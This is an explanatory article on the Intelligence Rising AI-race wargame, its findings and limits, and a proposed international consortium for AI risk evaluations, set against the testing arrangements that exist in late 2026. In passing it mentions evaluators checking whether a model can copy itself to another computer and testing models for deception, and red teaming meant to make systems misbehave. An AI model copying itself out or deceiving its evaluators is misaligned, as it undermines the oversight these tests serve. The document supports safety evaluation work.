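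That is the study's most striking result, since many of these players took AI risk seriously in their own lives. It is also easier to remember accurately that something never happened than that it happened often. But the game's time limit may explain some of the result. A team that waits on the final turn has no later turn in which to benefit, while a real company that delayed for six months would still be there afterwards.

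The teams usually split into national blocs. Players for China and Tencent tended to sit at the same table and plan together, though nobody had told them to. American companies generally sided with the US government but often wanted favourable regulation in return. They also deceived their government much more often than Chinese companies did.

One of the most common events was the theft of research secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Theft mattered most when one bloc led in AI and the other in cyber power, because a theft on the last turn could erase the AI lead.

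In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from reaching RTAI. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take its chip factories, which slowed AI progress but did not stop it. In a few games, conflict escalated to nuclear weapons. War never improved an ending. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to rush.

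Teams tended to negotiate agreements late, with little time left, and those talks usually failed. Few games produced a treaty to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the teams had put more work into verification. Usually at least one party with substantial research capacity still cheated.

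Governments mostly reacted to problems that AI had already caused. Some government players were still working on misinformation while companies were close to RTAI. In the study's example, global stability fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because nobody had dealt with the side effects of new AI or because the two governments had attacked each other.

The good endings almost always involved coordination, and the best chance came from treaties with strict verification and trust built over years. Pausing before RTAI also helped, though the facilitators thought this might be less realistic. Nearly every game had at least one team that championed safety, but that did not guarantee a good ending.

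### How the facilitators' views changed

The facilitators became much more worried that a race could lead to war. A state that is about to lose the race may see its rival's RTAI as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking first. The facilitators also came to believe that an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states is critical.

They also grew more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if Western states kept their autonomy, because they would prefer that to a global catastrophe. They could hold that preference without evidence from the games, but they need such evidence to see China as a fairly safe winner. Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. But most players were American or European, none of the games' listed locations was in China, and the facilitators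 noticed that many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles.

The same caution applies to American elections, which the game holds every two turns. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, trust and agreements usually suffered. Gruetzemacher drew on this in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), where he called race conditions "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". But the study also found that even American players were bad at switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. The outcomes after a Republican victory are therefore mostly evidence of what this group expected Republicans to do.

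Their experience with timelines is more persuasive. The designers made AI advance faster in the game than their own median estimates, partly for drama and partly to keep the politics familiar. Avin and colleagues listed this as a limitation in 2020, but by 2024 real progress was closer to the game's pace than to the designers' estimates.

### How much the rules decided

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, and they report that companies outran governments in most games. Other findings also partly reflect the game's design. Nationalising a company was harder in the United States partly because facilitators required extra rolls there to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. Coordination led to better endings partly because each separate deployment of RTAI added another roll that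 could go wrong.

These assumptions may well be right, but a game built on them can't confirm them. Players representing governments were free to act early and mostly did not, which is some evidence of how informed people behave under pressure. But the designers decided how much a government could do in a turn and how fast the problems arrived.

The facilitators' rulings are another source of doubt. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, cites the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who regards the adjudicator as a game's "dominant player" because adjudication controls the reality everyone else sees. Military handbooks distinguish between rigid adjudication (which follows fixed rules), free (which relies on judgement) and semi-rigid (in which the adjudicator can overrule the rules). Intelligence Rising mixes dice with a lot of judgement.

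Epstein used AI adjudicators to measure how much the method matters in a different game. They ruled on 378 scripted actions from nine games, with the same dice rolls each time. Running an AI judge again changed 3 to 6% of the outcomes when it could only adjust a rulebook's number, and 14 to 16% when it set the number itself. One of the exercise's published findings depended on only 15 rulings, and every re-run changed how often it appeared. People may be more or less consistent than these AI judges, but nobody has replayed the 43 games under another facilitator to find out.

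Gruetzemacher and his co-authors acknowledge most of this. They say that they designed, ran and interpreted the games, and that the three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They describe their players as mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. They also acknowledge that the game follows a few giant firms, while start-ups have produced much of the most innovative AI. They would like other teams to build and run their own games so the lessons can be compared.

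Their main defence is that Intelligence Rising is primarily for teaching, and that its open choice of actions also makes it useful for exploring plausible futures. A built-in race makes sense for both purposes. A flight simulator would train pilots poorly if its engines never failed. Exploration only requires events that could happen, so a single game in which stolen research sets off a war is enough reason for planners to consider that possibility.

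But the study also gives governments advice, such as assessing early whether to nationalise AI companies and preparing the legal options. That advice depends on how likely the dangerous scenarios are and whether nationalisation would help, and the games are weak evidence on both.

Role-play can sometimes predict behaviour. Avin and colleagues cite work by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's place. Groups that acted out the roles came much closer to what the real parties had decided. Those forecasts could be checked against known outcomes, which a race to RTAI does not yet have.

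If the game is for teaching, it should be judged mainly by whether people learn from it. The facilitators' impression was that players changed their minds about how transformative AI could be and how much cybersecurity matters. The team has also surveyed players before and after games. CSER promised publications based on these evaluations "shortly", and the preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues cites a forthcoming paper by Mani and others, which does not appear to have come out by late 2026.

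### Later versions and other games

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on newer research on governing advanced AI. The study leaves out every game that used it. Those games could help explain why the government teams were so slow. If players with a policy tree acted earlier and more inventively, part of the slowness in the 43 games came from asking people to invent AI regulation in half an hour. No comparison of the two sets of games seems to be public.

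The game has also kept up with the industry, and by March 2025, according to Axios, teams could play as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Gruetzemacher said that attempts at a much shorter version had failed and that online players tended to get distracted by their email. He hoped to run the game for members of the Trump administration.

Other groups have built similar exercises. Staff at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran a three-hour game for thirty people in December 2024, with an environmental activist and an investigative journalist alongside teams for major powers and technology companies. Contrary offers a role-play inspired by *AI 2027* in which an AI game master replaces both the facilitator and the dice. Dropping the dice removes luck but gives the game master even more control over the result.

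Laboratory games leave out most of this detail to test one thing at a time. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), anonymous pairs of participants each ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development. Whoever had taken the most development steps by the end achieved "technological supremacy". Falling behind pushed participants towards unsafe choices. This supports the facilitators' worry about runners-up, although choosing unsafe development is much less extreme than launching an attack. Games lasted at least five rounds and ten on average, so players couldn't be sure which round was the last, which makes the result less vulnerable to the last-turn problem in Intelligence Rising.

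AI models can also play these games. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google played the leaders of rival superpowers in 21 simulated nuclear crises, over 300 turns in all. The researchers systematically varied the scenarios, with a hard deadline in some and the fear of a first strike in others, to see how each situation affected the models' choices. This is harder to do with human players, who need an afternoon for every game and remember the last one. But the results describe how AI models behave in a crisis, and presidents and chief executives may behave quite differently.

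## How did the institute propose to test AI for risks to society?

In 2023 Gruetzemacher and colleagues, several of them at the institute, proposed an international consortium of AI developers and outside evaluators to organise the testing of AI systems for risks to society. At the time, few organisations could test a system in a way that every party to a treaty would trust. Verifying a treaty requires such tests, and in the games the best endings came from treaties with strict verification.

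The consortium would look for societal-scale risks, meaning risks of harm to whole societies or to humanity. The fuller definition, adapted from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, covers AI-caused risks to large social systems, such as supply chains, finance and geopolitical stability. It also covers risks to nations or other large groups if the harm is "sufficiently widespread". A war that AI helped start would count, but faulty self-driving cars normally would not. The definition sets no threshold for how widespread the harm must be. It is broader than "extreme risk", which Toby Shevlane and colleagues put at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought outside evaluators were looking only for extreme risks and neglecting the rest.

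An AI risk evaluation is an empirical test of what a system can do and what harm could follow. Evaluators might check whether a model can copy itself to another computer or help someone design a weapon. They often use red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. Other audits examine a company's policies or the products it builds on a model. In a 2023 survey, AI governance experts gave the highest priority, out of fifty possible policies, to risk assessment before release and tests for dangerous capabilities.

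### What was wrong with the testing

The abstract of *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations*, a version of the proposal written for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, lists three main problems: too little variety among evaluators, badly divided effort, and "races to the bottom" in standards.

The longer paper lists six outside evaluators as of September 2023. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that only RAND had a strong record of objective research, and that the other five had close ties to the developers they tested. Their list only partly supports the claim about close ties, because it names developers as partners of the Alignment Research Center but gives the partners of the other four as unknown. The field was small, and one of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which is on the list. Developers controlled who could study their systems closely, which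 favoured evaluators with personal connections.

To show how effort could be wasted, Gruetzemacher and colleagues imagined half of all evaluators testing for deception while nobody tested for concentration of power or long-term planning. Their own list of six evaluators is similar. Three worked on deception, and no entry mentions concentration of power or long-term planning, though two include unspecified "other" work.

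The race to the bottom comes from letting developers choose their evaluator. Suppose a developer needs a certificate from one accredited evaluator before releasing a model. In this invented example, one evaluator catches 80% of dangerous flaws, another catches 20%, and both charge the same fee. A developer in a hurry will choose the lenient one, because its certificate is just as valid. The thorough evaluator then loses customers until it relaxes its tests or closes.

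Lenient testing also makes its own failures harder to notice. When evaluators report few problems, testing seems less necessary, so companies spend less on it and become worse at finding problems. Countries can also compete by relaxing their rules, which may attract AI companies while much of the risk falls on people elsewhere.

### How the consortium would work

The consortium would act as an intermediary between developers, evaluators and governments. It would set standards, certify evaluators and advise regulators, but would not test systems itself. Governments could require by law that certified evaluators test systems before release.

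A developer would apply to the consortium before training a large system. The consortium would classify the system as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by how much computation its training would use. Frontier systems would undergo continuous red teaming during training, because nobody knows what new abilities might appear. Fringe systems, which are about as large as earlier frontier systems, would undergo equally strict tests but no open-ended search for new dangers. This would free the best evaluators for frontier systems, and software might eventually do some of the fringe testing. But as algorithms improve, a fringe system could have abilities that no earlier frontier system had. The proposal would let the consortium consider factors besides computation when classifying systems, but doesn't list them.

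For frontier systems, the consortium could choose several evaluators according to their strengths, and each would recommend approving or rejecting the system. If both evaluators in the example above tested the same model and their mistakes were independent, both would miss a dangerous flaw 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8), compared with 80% for the lenient evaluator alone. Evaluators with the same training and methods tend to miss the same flaws, so adding different ones would help more than adding similar ones. The 16% figure assumes that one rejection is enough to stop a release, but the proposal doesn't explain what happens when evaluators disagree.

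The consortium could also fix the price of each kind of test, and pay enough for tests of neglected risks that someone would do them. It would issue a limited number of certificates for each risk, so evaluators would have to compete on quality. American antitrust law might not allow price fixing without an exemption. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect competition to encourage low prices, which is hard to reconcile with fixing them.

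### Scaling policies and shared responses

The design builds on responsible scaling policies, in which a developer states the precautions it will take as its AI becomes more capable. Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, placed the models of the time at level 2, and required tests for warning signs of level 3. It also required Anthropic to define the warning signs of each level before training systems at the level below. The consortium would apply a similar series of levels to every developer.

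A policy written in advance can't list every danger. If evaluators found an unexpected one, the consortium would alert other developers and evaluators, much as security researchers share newly discovered software flaws, and then update its standards. It could also coordinate restrictions, including a joint pause in training or deployment, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this "coordinated evaluation-based risk response". They acknowledge that nobody had worked out in much detail what the restrictions should be or who should impose them. This function would also be the hardest to carry out, because the leading company would lose the most from a pause and players in the games rarely kept such agreements.

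### Models from other industries

Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for organisations that already did parts of this job.

| Organisation | What it does | What the consortium could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization | Sets aviation standards and audits member countries | A body that audits its own members |
| Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams | Connects cybersecurity teams | Fast adoption of new standards |
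| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Summarises climate research | Authoritative advice to governments |
| Geosynthetic Institute | Accredits laboratories and certifies fabrics used in soil engineering | Separate branches for separate functions |
| Quality Assurance International | Certifies organic products | The power to withhold a label |
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Charges member states according to the size of their economies | One vote per member, whatever it pays |

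None of these closely matches the proposed consortium. The aviation body audits governments, not companies that earn money by passing. Organic certification works even if some countries ignore it, because a country that admits falsely labelled food doesn't force anyone else to accept it. But an unsafe AI system in one country could harm people everywhere, so the consortium would need very wide participation.

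Funding for the consortium was also unsettled. Evaluators could charge developers and pass on part of the fees to the consortium, but this would make it depend on the companies it oversees. Government money would expose it to threats of budget cuts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also suggest combining the two, or collecting contributions from member states, as CERN does. Large member states have sometimes sought more influence at CERN because they paid more, but they mostly failed.

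Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommended starting by gathering feedback, studying similar organisations and holding a workshop. A new team would then write a detailed plan and raise money before appointing a board and admitting evaluators. If support was weak, the consortium could begin with a trial involving a few evaluators and at least one developer, or with standards alone. No such consortium appears to exist in late 2026.

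### Developers as members

The main difficulty is that developers would belong to the organisation that judges their systems. It makes sense to include them because they control access to the systems and know them best. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that the consortium could fail if developers joined to weaken its standards or turned it into a lobbying group.

The main proposed safeguard is to give members with a conflict of interest a passive role, with no say in decisions or standards. Expert panels with no conflicts would award the certificates. Policymakers, academics and risk specialists would sit on the governing body, and outsiders would audit the consortium's transparency. The consortium might also hide evaluators' identities from developers so that evaluators would not lose future work over a rejection, though the field may be too small for this to succeed.

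The passive role would help most after the consortium had written its first standards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect the founding members to agree on those standards by consensus, so any developer that was a full member at that stage could block a strict rule. Evaluators also have their own interests, since they would earn fees from compulsory tests, and a limit on certificates would protect existing holders from new competitors.

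Researchers at Google DeepMind had argued that developers should do most testing of capabilities themselves, partly because new systems contain unfamiliar components that outsiders would struggle to assess. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reply that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects highly secret nuclear sites. This is a good answer to worries about secrecy but a weaker one to worries about expertise, because nuclear inspectors know what they are looking for, while an AI evaluator may have to discover a danger that nobody has seen before.

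Governments could avoid the membership problem by testing systems themselves. In 2021, Jack Clark and Whittlestone, Gruetzemacher's co-author on the three levels of transformative AI, had recommended that governments build the capacity to do this.

### What exists in late 2026

The organisations that now test AI are closer to that alternative. In November 2024, governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Companies take part in some discussions without being members.

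The network has begun to develop shared standards. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by UK AISI, which coordinates the network, members agreed that evaluators should state what each test is for, report uncertainty and describe their methods so that others can repeat them. They had not settled which measures to prioritise, what information to share or how flexible report templates should be. The consortium was meant to deal with the same questions.

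Governments also test models before release. In May 2026 the US government signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which replaced the US AI Safety Institute, does the testing, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). But Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that in August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models, so other evaluators can't adopt or criticise it.

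SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The companies' minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors could start before there are standards to check against.

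Under the commitments, each company hires its own auditor, so it still has an incentive to choose a lenient one. An auditor may be strict anyway to protect its reputation, and one that monitors a company for years may notice things a single test would miss. But none of these arrangements certifies evaluators for particular societal-scale risks or assigns them independently of the developer.

Most of the proposed joint response to danger is also missing. In October the US task force on AI told companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Reporting is a necessary first step, but the consortium would also have warned other developers and coordinated any restrictions.

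These similarities are not evidence that the paper influenced governments or companies. Many researchers were proposing international AI institutions in 2023, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on several of their proposals.

### Risks that model tests can miss

Societal-scale risks include structural risks, which come from how AI interacts with institutions and incentives. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that little work existed on evaluating them. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), which lists the institute among his affiliations, set out a framework for studying them.

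Kilian drew on research into complex systems to classify structural risks by their causes. Sometimes existing conditions make AI more dangerous, as when competition leads a company to release a model before testing it properly. AI can also change the conditions, for example by making biological weapons easier to design. The two effects can reinforce each other in a feedback loop, as when fear of a rival leads a government to invest in AI, which alarms the rival and leads it to invest more.

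Kilian then traced these risks to changes in trust, power and incentives, at levels from the individual to the whole world. The result is a classification and a research agenda that includes scenario mapping and computer simulations. It does not estimate how likely the risks are. Some examples are also uncertain. For example, Kilian describes the role of social media algorithms in political polarisation as "widely believed", which is weaker than showing that they caused it.

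Pilditch (2024), who also co-wrote the consortium proposal, examines organisations' growing use of language models for advice on policy and strategy in the institute report *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*. In these areas, information is incomplete and mistakes can take years to appear. Because the mistakes are hard to see, trust in the models grows and people get less practice at making such decisions themselves. If many organisations use similar models, they may also make the same mistake at once. Evaluators could test how well a model reasons under uncertainty, but they would need information from outside the laboratory to know how many governments and companies relied on its advice.
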